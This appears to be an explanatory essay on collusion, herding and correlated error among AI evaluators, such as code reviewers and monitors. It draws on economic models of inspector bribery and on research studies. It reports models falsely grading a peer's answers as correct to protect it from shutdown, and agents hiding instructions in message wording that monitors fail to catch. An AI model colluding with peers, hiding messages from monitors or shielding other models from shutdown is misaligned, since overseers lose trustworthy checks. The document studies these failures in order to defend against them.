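# Collusion between AI evaluators that can communicate

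## What a lateral channel between AI evaluators is

An AI evaluator is a running AI model that grades, reviews or monitors the work of another AI system. Organisations often assign several evaluators to the same piece of work so that one may catch what another misses. A lateral channel is any path by which those evaluators can influence one another, such as messages, a shared notes file or a memory that persists after the job ends. Evaluators can use such a channel to correct each other's mistakes, but it can also make their judgements so dependent on one another that several evaluators provide no more of a check than one.

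Suppose a software team has an AI agent write most of its code. Whenever the agent proposes a change, three copies of one model review it, and each approves or rejects it. A human engineer reads only the three verdicts and merges the change if all three approve. The engineer treats three approvals as better evidence than one, but they are better only to the extent that the reviews are independent.

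Similar products exist. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual from the AI company Anthropic for an experimental feature of its coding tool, includes a sample instruction that starts three reviewers on a single change, one each for security, performance and test coverage. A lead session then combines their findings. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a separate product in which several agents examine a change in parallel and their findings appear as comments on the code. These findings don't approve or block the change. Anthropic's customers see much more than the engineer in the example does.

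Each running copy of the model is called an instance. The three instances share the same weights, the numbers that were fixed in training and determine how the model responds to an input. Their contexts can still differ. Context is the text available to an instance: its instructions, the code, and whatever it has read or written so far. An instance carries nothing from one job to the next unless somebody arranges it. Anthropic describes its programming interface as stateless by default, so the application has to send the whole conversation again with every request. Similarly, a stateless evaluator reads the change, returns a verdict, and leaves nothing for its next run to read.

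Persistent memory is stored text that later sessions of an agent, or other agents, can read, so a new session doesn't have to start without any record of earlier ones. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model checks a directory of files before it starts a task, writes down what it learns, and reads the files back in later conversations. The developer decides where the files are stored, and two evaluators share a memory if they use the same directory.

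A monitor is an evaluator that watches for misbehaviour. It is untrusted if nobody has established that it is honest, so an untrusted monitor may still be honest.

### Lateral and vertical communication

Communication between reviewers is lateral, while communication between levels is vertical, as when the engineer sends instructions to the reviewers and they send back verdicts. Anthropic's coding tool allows both. A subagent returns its result to the agent that started it, while members of an agent team message one another by name. Each member's mailbox is a file on the user's computer.

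The two designs overlap. Subagents that the main agent has named can also message each other. Once a user has switched on the team feature, which is off by default, any subagent that the main agent names launches as a full team member. Anthropic warns that teams can therefore form when nobody asked for one, so a user who asked for three separate reviews may get reviewers that message each other.

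Vertical communication can also make reviewers lenient together. The owner of a code repository can add a file named REVIEW.md, and Anthropic's review product pastes its contents into every reviewing agent's instructions with the highest priority. One rule Anthropic suggests for this file tells reviewers to hold back new minor complaints after the first round. The reviewers then all become more lenient because of the owner's instruction, without influencing one another. The file would become a lateral channel only if an evaluator could edit it.

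### The kinds of lateral channel

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as interacting either by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. For evaluators, it helps to divide these changes into notes and traces, and to add a case in which nothing passes between the evaluators.

Direct messages are the most obvious channel and the easiest to monitor. In one mode of Anthropic's tool, a classifier checks each message between agents before delivery and can block it.

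Shared notes and shared memory are slower channels. One evaluator writes something, and another reads it an hour or a month later, perhaps without knowing who wrote it or why. The channel can be a task list, a findings document or a memory directory. Agents can also create one themselves, as OpenAI's internal agents did with an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

Evaluators can also pass information through the work they review. A plug-in with the same name as Anthropic's *Code Review*, with more than 438,000 installs, runs five "independent reviewers" on a change. One studies the history of the code, another reads comments on earlier changes, and another checks the comments inside the code. This is sensible practice, but it means that a remark one evaluator left on an earlier change can reach the evaluator of a later one. This route would probably be left off a list of communication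 channels.

Evaluators can also coordinate through similarity alone. Three instances with the same weights and the same input will tend towards the same verdict without any contact, and an instance can predict what its copy will do from what it would do itself. An overseer can switch off messages, separate the memory directories, and hide the code's history, though hiding the history makes the review somewhat worse. But the similarity remains as long as the evaluators come from the same model, and a surprising amount remains even when they don't.

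### Collusion, herding and correlated error

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, describes collusion as undesired cooperation between AI agents. For evaluators, it can be defined more narrowly as coordination that defeats the purpose of the check, whether or not they agreed on it openly. Evaluators can also all approve for two other reasons, which need separate names.

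Suppose the proposed change contains a flaw that lets one customer read another customer's invoices, and all three reviewers approve it. The engineer sees the same three approvals whether the cause is collusion, herding or correlated error. The reviewers collude if two of them notice the flaw and, after an exchange of messages, all three leave it out of their reviews to keep the coding agent's record clean. Herding occurs when evaluators adopt one another's opinions in good faith, so their judgments are no longer independent. For example, one reviewer might honestly conclude that the access checks are fine and tell the others, who then drop their doubts. Correlated error occurs when the reviewers exchange no messages but all miss the flaw because their training left them with the same blind spot.

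Correlated error is large enough that it has to be the baseline for everything else. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it among AI judges that had no contact with each other. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and the researchers compared the picks with trusted answers. They then converted the number of judges, n, into an effective number of independent judges:

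n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if ρ is zero, and as only one if ρ is one. A bank of ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt, had a ρ of 0.206 and counted as 3.5. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they counted as 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This count measures how much separate evidence a panel supplies. A panel with a low count can still be accurate, and the majority vote of these three judges was right on 93% of the items.

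It is less clear whether evaluators from one company are more alike than evaluators from several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main dataset, where the correlation was 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between strong judges from different providers. The closest to identical copies in their data were two judges trained from the same base model that differed only in random seed. Their correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

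Agreement among evaluators that can talk is weak evidence of collusion by itself. A fair test compares their agreement with that of the same evaluators when they cannot talk, and attributes only the increase to the channel.

### Three forms of collusion, and the evidence for each

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes three forms of collusion, each of which requires different evidence. The agents in the paper were sellers in a simulated market, but the classification also applies fairly well to reviewers.

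Some collusion is visible in the agents' messages, as when two sellers agree on a price or two reviewers agree to let a change through. In principle, anyone who reads the messages has the evidence. But in Denamganaï's market, one seller of a colluding pair announced its intention openly ("Sticking with my ask this hour", an ask being the price a seller demands), and a monitor model that read only that seller's messages flagged none of ten markets, because one seller's remark does not look like coordination. When the monitor was given every seller's messages, it flagged nine of ten markets in which nobody was colluding, because ordinary sellers talked freely about price floors.

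A private code hides an instruction in the wording of an innocent-looking message. Denamganaï's two sellers had a convention in which a message that began with S meant "hold your ask" and one that began with L meant "lower it". To everyone else, the messages looked like bland remarks about the market. Closer reading does not expose such a code, so the evidence has to come from the recipient's behaviour. If rewording a message without altering its meaning changes how the recipient behaves but not how an uninvolved agent behaves, the original wording carried information beyond its plain meaning.

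Shared incentives can lead agents to collude without hiding anything in their messages. In another set of markets, the same two sellers learned that their bonus depended on their combined profit, and their messages stayed neutral. Neither the monitor nor the rewording test could identify these markets, and Denamganaï considers this form of collusion beyond the reach of both. The equivalent among reviewers would be a reward that each receives when the change is approved. The overseer can still test the verdicts themselves by comparing them with a known right answer, then changing the reward to see whether the verdicts change.

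These results come from one market, one model and ten runs per condition. The experimenter wrote the code and scripted the sender's messages, so the experiment shows that a model will follow a private code when instructed to, but not whether it would invent one.

### What deliberate collusion needs

Evaluators can collude on purpose only if they have a reason to be lenient, a partner that shares that reason, a way to coordinate, and a low chance of being detected.

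The reason to collude can come from a reward, as with the sellers' joint bonus, but it can also arise without one. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them took steps to protect another model from shutdown, although no one had asked them to and the researchers had only told them about past dealings with that model. Rates of protection reached 99% for peers that had been cooperative. The preprint *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a scenario in which the model grades another agent's answers under a company policy that shuts down any agent below a threshold score, 80 in one version, and the agent's honest score falls short. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical grounds for marking wrong answers as correct and cited the threshold as its motive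 in its reasoning, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused such tasks. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found the tendency about equally strong at successive stages of the later training of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, though the type of misbehaviour changed.

These experiments supply a motive and stop there. The evaluator shielded the agent it was grading, and no second evaluator had to go along.

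The number of partners a lenient evaluator needs depends on how the overseer combines the verdicts. If one rejection blocks the change, every reviewer who sees the flaw has to stay silent. If a majority decides, two of three reviewers are enough. If each reviewer covers a different class of fault, as in Anthropic's review product, only one may be able to catch a security flaw, and that reviewer's silence is enough to let it through.

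Random assignment makes it harder for colluding reviewers to find a partner. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of scientific conferences in which some reviewers formed rings to favour each other's papers. With 10,000 reviewers and random assignment, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. When the conference granted 30% of the members' bids to review their allies, the share was 71.0%. The three reviewers in the code example are at the end of this range where collusion is easiest. They always review together instead of being assigned at random, and if their shared weights dispose one to leniency, the other two are probably lenient as well.

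A lateral channel gives evaluators a way to coordinate, though similar evaluators may sometimes manage without one. The chance of detection depends heavily on when the overseer looks and what the overseer knows. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) covers a committee task in which colluding agents try to vote through a chosen target. After the vote, a trivial rule (flag the episode if anyone voted for the target) separates successful collusion from honest episodes almost perfectly. Before the vote, using only the discussion, the best detector tested caught 20% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The engineer who reads three verdicts is worse off than an overseer in either case. That engineer never sees the discussion and can't apply the rule without knowing which verdict is wrong.

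Evaluators can also drift into leniency with none of the four conditions in place. Suppose one reviewer correctly notes in a shared memory that a team's test files rarely have problems. The next reviewer reads the note, spends less effort on the test files, finds nothing, and adds a line confirming it. After twenty changes, no one is checking the tests, even though every entry honestly reported what its writer found.

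## Side agreements among human inspectors, and how AI evaluators differ

Human inspectors also talk to one another, and much of what they share is useful. For example, a building inspector who hears from a colleague that a contractor closes up walls before anyone has checked the wiring can ask to see behind the plaster on her next visit. Official forms rarely have space for such information. Gossip also disciplines inspectors, because one who approves everything soon gets a reputation for it and colleagues stop relying on his approval.

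The same conversations let inspectors agree to overlook violations. An inspector tempted by a bribe can learn from office talk which contractors pay quietly and which colleagues would report him. Reputation makes a promise of silence believable, because anyone who breaks it has to keep working with the people he exposed. Where inspectors value loyalty over the rules, one who reports a colleague may end up with a worse reputation than the colleague.

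Economists have worked out what an employer must pay to keep inspectors honest under these conditions. Their work is a good starting point for AI evaluators, partly because it is clear where the models don't apply.

### The price of an honest report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three parties. The agent does the work. The principal owns the result but can't observe the work directly, so it employs a supervisor to watch the agent and report. In the code example, the engineer is the principal, a reviewer is the supervisor and the coding agent is the agent. The supervisor can hide evidence of a fault but can't forge it. Since the agent gains when the evidence stays hidden, it can offer the supervisor part of that gain in return for silence. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce communication within the organisation and the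 effort supervisors make.

Suppose that hiding a fault is worth R to the agent. In the original model the supervisor receives the whole bribe, but in later versions some of it is lost, because secret payments are awkward to make and a favour is rarely worth as much to the recipient as the giver put into it. If a fraction k arrives, the agent can pay at most R and the supervisor can receive at most kR. The principal can therefore prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor at least kR for an honest report. If the reward is smaller, the agent can offer a bribe that leaves both the agent and the supervisor better off.

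With R = 100 and k = 0.6, the supervisor has to earn at least 60 for an honest report. If the principal audits inspectors' bank accounts and bars them from taking jobs with the firms they inspect, k might fall to 0.3, and a reward of 30 would be enough. The principal saves 30 on every fault reported, even if no one would have offered a bribe, because the reward has to match the best bribe the agent could have offered. Lowering R also reduces the required reward. Halving the penalty for a fault halves the reward for reporting it, but the agent then has less reason to avoid the fault.

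Tirole's side agreement is between the inspector and the inspected. To see the effect of contact among inspectors, suppose three of them can each see the fault, and the principal pays only the first to report it. If the inspectors can't make binding promises to one another, the agent has to compensate each one for the full reward that inspector could claim by reporting alone. With a reward of 20, that costs the agent 20 / 0.6, or about 33, per inspector, and the three payments use up the entire 100. If the reward is above 20, the agent can't afford to bribe all three.

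If the three inspectors can make an agreement and enforce it among themselves, they give up only one reward between them. The agent can cover that with a single payment of about 33, and the principal is back to offering 60. Talk alone does not have this effect, since each inspector could still break the agreement and collect the reward. The damage comes from binding promises, and among people reputation is usually what makes them binding.

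Rewards for reporting make it profitable for an inspector who can forge evidence to invent faults, or to threaten to. They can also fail when the inspector never looked, because there are then no findings to report. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguished agreements to misreport what an inspection found from agreements not to inspect at all. They showed that the principal can ignore the second kind when inspection is cheap and likely to find something.

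Retaliation is another difficulty. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out in their work on whistleblowing that an agent can threaten likely informers, and that a principal who reacts strongly to every report makes the informer easy to identify. The principal may do better to make its reactions a less reliable sign that someone has reported, for instance by sometimes investigating without a report.

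### Pay that the briber cannot see

Inspectors more often earn a wage than a fee per fault. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) studies inspectors who lose their wage if the principal catches them in a false report. It finds that the principal can sometimes deter crime more cheaply by setting the wage at random and telling only the inspector the amount.

Suppose a contractor gains 40 by breaking a rule and faces a penalty of 100 if the inspector reports it. The principal detects one false report in five, and the inspector receives the full amount of any bribe. An inspector who would lose a wage of w if caught has an expected loss of 0.2w from lying, so any bribe above that is worth taking. If the contractor knows the wage, he can offer slightly more than 0.2w and keep the rest of his gain. To leave him no gain after the bribe, the principal has to pay the inspector 40 /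 0.2 = 200.

Now suppose that four inspectors in ten earn 200, the other six earn nothing, and the contractor can't tell them apart. (The wage is best read as a premium over what the inspector could earn elsewhere.) A bribe of just over 40 would be enough for any of them, but it would use up the contractor's whole gain. A token bribe works only on the six who earn no premium, so the contractor faces a 40% chance of losing 100, which also cancels his gain of 40. Either way he gains nothing by breaking the rule, and the average premium is 80 instead of 200. The paper's 2017 working version derives the cheapest schedule, which spreads wages across the whole range from 0 to 200 and lowers the average in this example to about 47. Ortner and Chassang calculate that random pay saves more than half the cost whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain.

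New York City once did something similar in Operation Ampscam. Police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes to approve poor work. Contractors had no way to tell these officers from ordinary inspectors.

The scheme fails if inspectors can prove to a contractor what they earn. It can also backfire, because real inspectors already differ in how much they would mind lying, and contractors can't see that either. On the same budget, random pay deters more crime than fixed pay if strong reluctance to lie is rarer than weak reluctance throughout the relevant range, and less if strong reluctance is more common.

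To find out how to change pay so that crime falls, the principal can compare reports from inspectors on different wages under the existing scheme, while contractors behave the same way towards all of them. Shifting the budget slightly towards the wages at which inspectors report more will reduce crime. The principal can't tell whether a change in pay has reduced crime by counting reports before and after it, because a fall in reports may mean less crime or more bribery. Ortner and Chassang prove that total reports can move in either direction whether crime rises or falls.

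### What is different about AI evaluators

An AI evaluator has no salary or career to lose, so its expected loss from lying, 0.2w in the example, is zero unless something else replaces the wage. Developers reward and penalise models during training, which changes the models' weights, but an instance usually receives nothing for doing a job. Its instructions can include a 50-point penalty for missing a fault, but the penalty matters only to the extent that training has disposed the model to act on it.

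Evaluators with identical weights lack much of the private information that makes human bribery hard to arrange. The contractor had to guess what kind of inspector he was facing, whereas copies of one model can largely predict each other. An overseer can restore some uncertainty by giving each instance different confidential stakes, but this works less well if the evaluators can communicate, because they can share their instructions. The contractor also has reason to doubt a human inspector, who might overstate his salary to get a larger bribe, while copies that want the same outcome have less reason to mislead each other.

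Unlike a human inspector's memory, an AI evaluator's memory can be wiped or copied. The overseer can wipe it between jobs to remove every favour owed and every grudge, but this also removes useful warnings, such as one about a contractor who closes up his walls before they are inspected. Copying one memory file can give a thousand instances the same opinion of a coding agent at once, whereas office gossip takes weeks to spread and loses detail.

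Employers also rotate inspectors between sites so that relationships don't form. Rotating AI evaluators may achieve less when the replacement is the same model with the same dispositions. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether collusion between language-model agents continues after a partner with no memory of earlier episodes joins.

The overseer's largest advantage with AI evaluators is the ability to rerun an evaluation without a colleague's influence. The overseer can save an evaluator's full input, delete the other evaluator's message, run the same model again and see whether the verdict changes. A human inspector cannot repeat an inspection as if he had never heard his colleague's remark. A single rerun is weak evidence, because a model's output usually varies somewhat at random, but the overseer can run many.

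If replay raised the chance of catching a false report from one in five to four in five, the fixed wage in the example would fall from 200 to 50. Four in five is probably optimistic, because replay can show that a message influenced a verdict but not which verdict was right. An evaluator that is lenient for reasons unrelated to the message will also be lenient in every rerun.

### What takes the place of the bribe and of reputation

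A shared goal can have the same effect as a bribe without any payment, as in the peer-preservation experiments. In Tirole's terms, an evaluator that wants to protect the coding agent benefits directly from hiding the agent's fault. If keeping the agent in service is worth 100 to the evaluator, an honest report has to be worth 100 to it as well. Making side payments harder doesn't lower that amount, because there is no payment to obstruct. This seriously limits the economic approach. The overseer would have to change the evaluator's goal or choose evaluators that don't share it.

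The overseer can also supply the bribe by accident, by rewarding evaluators for agreeing with one another when right answers are hard to obtain. Suppose each of three reviewers earns 10 points for voting with the majority, and the overseer checks one change in five against the truth. A reviewer that notices the invoice flaw and expects the other two to approve earns 10 points by keeping quiet. If it reports the flaw, it earns a bonus only when the overseer checks that change, so the bonus must exceed 50 points for reporting to earn more on average. Doubling the rate of checks would lower that threshold to 25 points. Removing the reward for agreement would lower it to zero, without larger bonuses or more checks.

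Reputation needs a record and a subject. For AI evaluators, the record is a memory file or a log, and the overseer decides who can read it. A person's reputation belongs to that person, but an AI instance may exist for only ten minutes, and its colleagues can know in advance only about the model it runs on. A reviewer that has learned that a certain model never reports its peers can apply that knowledge to every copy it meets, including one that started a second ago. Wiping an individual instance's memory does not remove this kind of reputation if training has already put it in the weights.

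### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Competition authorities break up price-fixing cartels by rewarding members who report them. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), the United States guarantees amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first firm that confesses, and the European Union and many other economies have adopted similar policies. Some countries also pay individual whistleblowers. Each conspirator then has to worry that another will confess first.

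*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The agents are task workers and robots, but the same incentives apply to evaluators. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and gets it back when it leaves if it has behaved. An agent that reports a conspiracy receives the deposits of the other conspirators. Only the first valid report counts, and it earns nothing if it is made after the damage is done. To discourage false accusations, the reporter must put down a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report. A ring signature hides the reporter's identity by proving cryptographically that some member of a group signed the report without revealing which one.

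In the main simulation, ten agents drew on a pool of 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each. The experimenters picked between two and five of them to collude, either by steering tasks to one another or by physically blocking the rest. When two agents blocked the others and nobody reported it, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3%. One valid report brought it back to 70.5%. The experimenters had fixed the number of whistleblowers in advance, so the recovery is little evidence of whether agents would choose to report.

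The more informative test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to make the agents' decisions, and measured the share of agents that colluded at different deposits. With no deposit, all the agents colluded. With the randomness of the models' output set to zero, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, the pay for ten tasks, and DeepSeek stopped at 2,000. At the highest randomness tested, collusion fell close to zero for all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

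Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the scheme one at a time. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Without the reward for reporting, ChatGPT's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%, and DeepSeek's rose back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000, even though the larger penalty should have deterred it more. This is hard to explain if the models are calculating agents.

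Liu and colleagues also recommend a much smaller deposit than their proof requires. They prove that reporting always pays better than colluding if the deposit is at least half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit on each. Honest agents in the simulation earned about 7,000 for some 70 tasks, so the profit was the full 100 per task. With 1,000 tasks, the guarantee requires a deposit of 50,000, but they recommend 2,000. The bound is very cautious, since it assumes that two colluders take every task, and a much smaller deposit may well be enough in practice. But the proof doesn't cover a deposit that small, so the low collusion rates show only how three models responded to the stakes they were given.

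A demonstration with two robot arms and a small robot car had a similar result. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for getting in the other arm's way, and the car started an auction between the two. With the scheme in force, the models controlling the robots declined to collude, and several volunteered to report others. The demonstration did not measure a rate of collusion.

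The design would have several weaknesses if used with a panel of code reviewers. The signature hides the reporter among all ten agents, but if only two conspirators knew of the plot, the betrayed one knows who reported it. The argument for betrayal also assumes that one agent can defect while the others don't, which is doubtful for copies that tend to make the same choice. And a reviewer that protects the coding agent because they share goals may be willing to lose its deposit.

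Verifying a report is harder still. Liu and colleagues assume an honest manager who can confirm a report by watching whether the accused agents do what the reporter predicted. This works when the predicted action is easy to see, such as a robot car parking in front of a workspace. But a reviewer that kept quiet about the invoice flaw looks the same as one that missed it, so before taking anyone's deposit, the overseer needs evidence that the reviewer noticed the flaw. A saved exchange of messages might provide it. Without such evidence, the overseer would fine honest reviewers for their mistakes.

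## What honest discussion between evaluators gains and costs

Reviewers can make the same mistake even when all of them are honest. Suppose the three code reviewers want only to find faults, get no reward for agreeing, and can talk before they vote. One of them may point out a fault the others missed, or talk them out of a correct judgment.

The gain is clearest when the reviewers know different things. Suppose one notices that the code takes the customer's number from the web address, and another has read an old comment warning that customers can edit that address. Neither fact looks like a fault by itself, so both approve. A single message between them could uncover the invoice flaw, but no method of counting votes will, because nobody has voted against the change.

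Psychologists have studied this problem since 1985 with tasks called hidden profiles. As *Consilience* (2026) explains, the facts everyone in the group has point to a plausible wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that members hold individually. Human groups often fail at this, partly because they spend much more of the discussion on facts they all have than on facts held by individual members.

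Groups of language models also have trouble pooling what their members know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of tasks that can be solved with all the facts but not with just the shared facts and one private clue. Groups built from 15 different models kept settling on wrong answers even though their members together had all the information they needed. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling it.

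### The arithmetic of following one opinion

Suppose each of three reviewers misses a fault 20% of the time, and any one rejection blocks the change. The fault gets through only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose they talk, and with probability 0.3 they simply follow one reviewer's opinion, which is wrong 20% of the time. Otherwise they stay independent. The chance that all three miss the fault becomes:

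0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.0656

That is about 6.6%, or eight times as many missed faults. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a little following can remove most of the benefit of a panel. To return to 0.8% with the same amount of following, the discussion would have to cut each reviewer's own miss rate from 20% to about 2.7%.

Discussion does less harm if the majority decides. Three independent reviewers then let 10.4% of faults through, which rises to 13.3% if they follow one another as much as before. Discussion can also help more, because in 9.6% of cases exactly one reviewer finds the fault and could win over the others. But in 38.4% of cases exactly one reviewer misses it, and that reviewer might win over the others too. Discussion therefore reduces missed faults only if a lone reviewer who is right is more than four times as likely to win over the others as a lone reviewer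 who is wrong.

### Why honest reviewers follow

A reviewer can reasonably follow earlier verdicts even when its own reading disagrees with them. Suppose the reviewers vote in turn and see the earlier verdicts. Half of all changes contain a fault, and each reviewer's own reading is right 80% of the time. If the first two approve, the odds are 16 to 1 that the change is sound, assuming the second would have trusted its own reading in a tie. If the third reviewer's own reading points to a fault, that is evidence of 4 to 1 in the other direction. The combined odds still favour approval by 4 to 1, so the third reviewer approves.

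All three reviewers reasoned correctly, yet the panel now unanimously approves 4% of faulty changes instead of 0.8%. The third reviewer gave its best guess about the change, but the engineer needed its independent reading. Economists described such information cascades in 1992, and *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines them in AI agents.

Models also conform when they have less reason to. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, people went along with a unanimous wrong answer about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) ran a similar test on language models. In one version, Llama3-70B conformed in 69.9% of cases when six other agents agreed, and in 32.6% when only three did. A single dissenter doesn't always reduce conformity. In another version, Qwen2-72B conformed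 more when one of the six disagreed with the rest. Those models are old now, but frontier models still conform, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which put the same question to a model many times, with and without a made-up consensus.

### Panels that discuss and panels that vote

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of panel directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technical subject, and a panel of judges then decided which statement was true. The researchers planted a correct general belief about the subject in some judges and a false one in the rest. They ran each case twice, once with most judges holding the correct belief and once with most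 holding the false one, so the design should give an overall accuracy near 50%.

A panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 53.8% of the time when the judges voted separately and 50.0% when they discussed freely, a difference that could be due to chance. Panels did clearly worse, at 44.0%, when the judges were forced to agree. Most of that drop occurred in panels where two of the three judges had started with the correct belief. Those panels' accuracy fell from 92.6% before the discussion to 81.9% after it.

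Judges who changed their answer mostly moved towards the majority. In free discussion, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, 53.8% of minority judges did. In free discussion, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested mixed panels, with judges drawn from five models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered it for panels of seven copies of one model. The mixed judges had also received different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

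Discussion can also strengthen a judge's existing biases. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers and then debate its verdict with a critic. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that should not matter, such as swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts stayed the same after a swap 82.1% of the time before the debate and 71.5% after one round, and the rate barely recovered after two more rounds. Verdicts also became less stable when the prompt claimed that most people preferred one of the answers. The pattern held across every pairing of judge and critic. However, the instructions encouraged the critic to disagree, so some of the instability may come from the judge wavering under criticism rather than from a stronger bias towards the first or longer answer.

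The order in which evaluators speak can also affect their verdict. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three GPT-5.5 agents the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert, and asked them whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The first agent to speak tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured. Depending on the order, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% on a set of scientific claims, but it varied by at most four points on each of the other five datasets. The agents said little new in the second round of argument. Even so, on one dataset they were right 83.6% of the time when they could read the earlier round and 78.8% when they could not, so discussion can help copies of one model even when they have identical evidence.

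*Debate or Vote* (2025) explains mathematically why discussion often changes little. In its model, an agent treats each answer it receives as evidence for that answer, regardless of who gave it or how good the argument was. Right and wrong answers then gain support in proportion to how common they already are. An agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any one discussion, but its expected value stays the same (a martingale), and a majority vote before the discussion would capture most of the gain. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents who are right express more confidence and the others take that confidence into account. In Carro and colleagues' uniform panels, minority judges who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, but they were no more likely to keep their verdicts.

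### Recording separate verdicts first

An overseer can try to get the benefit of discussion without losing the evaluators' independent verdicts. Each evaluator first works alone and records a verdict with its evidence, and nobody can alter this record afterwards. The evaluators then discuss the case and give a second verdict, and the overseer keeps both. The Delphi method, long used with human experts, adds anonymity. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) adapts it for language models. A mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments without saying who held them, and the panel then revises its estimates.

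The record preserves what each evaluator found before the others could influence its judgment. If a reviewer first rejects a change and later approves it, the engineer can check whether another reviewer supplied a fact that answers the objection. If none did, the engineer can keep the rejection. The record helps only if the overseer uses it. Ji's agents also reasoned separately in the first round, but the first speaker still swayed the panel because only the final verdicts counted.

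*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for this procedure. Its jurors look for faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Each juror first lists its findings alone. A moderator that can't see the problem or the solution then runs a discussion, calling on jurors to defend or concede disputed points. The score balances the share of faulty steps found against the share of sound steps left alone. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 together, 13 points above the best copy alone. A single Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7.

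Much of this gain came from the jurors' separate findings rather than the discussion. Flagging every step that any juror had flagged achieved most of the gain, and did better than discussion in two of the six juries tested. A majority vote on each step did much worse because jurors seldom flagged the same step. Ma and colleagues likewise found that an additional judge that read several separate verdicts was nearly as consistent as a single judge, usually within about 2%.

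Having evaluators judge separately cannot remove errors they share through common training. The earlier formula also covers this case if 0.3 is the chance that a fault falls in a shared blind spot, where the reviewers either all catch it or all miss it. The panel then misses 6.6% of faults even if its members never communicate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) saw errors cluster much as Hossain and colleagues did. All nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of those items were open to dispute, but difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

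Evidence from outside the models can help correct errors they share. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced the verdicts of some judges on a code-review panel with test results. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on cases where the vote was close, but did not rise on the others. On one pair of benchmarks, this raised the panel's overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The tests alone scored 87.6%, so using them without the panel would have been more accurate.

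### The choice between discussion and isolation

Open discussion can help reviewers find a fault by combining facts that look harmless separately. It also gives a lone reviewer who is right a chance to persuade the others, whereas under majority voting without discussion that reviewer always loses. Discussion can clear up false alarms too, because a colleague can point out the line that shows an objection is mistaken. Without discussion, if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes and any rejection blocks a change, three independent reviewers will block 27% of sound changes. An engineer who faces that many false alarms may soon start overriding rejections, including correct ones.

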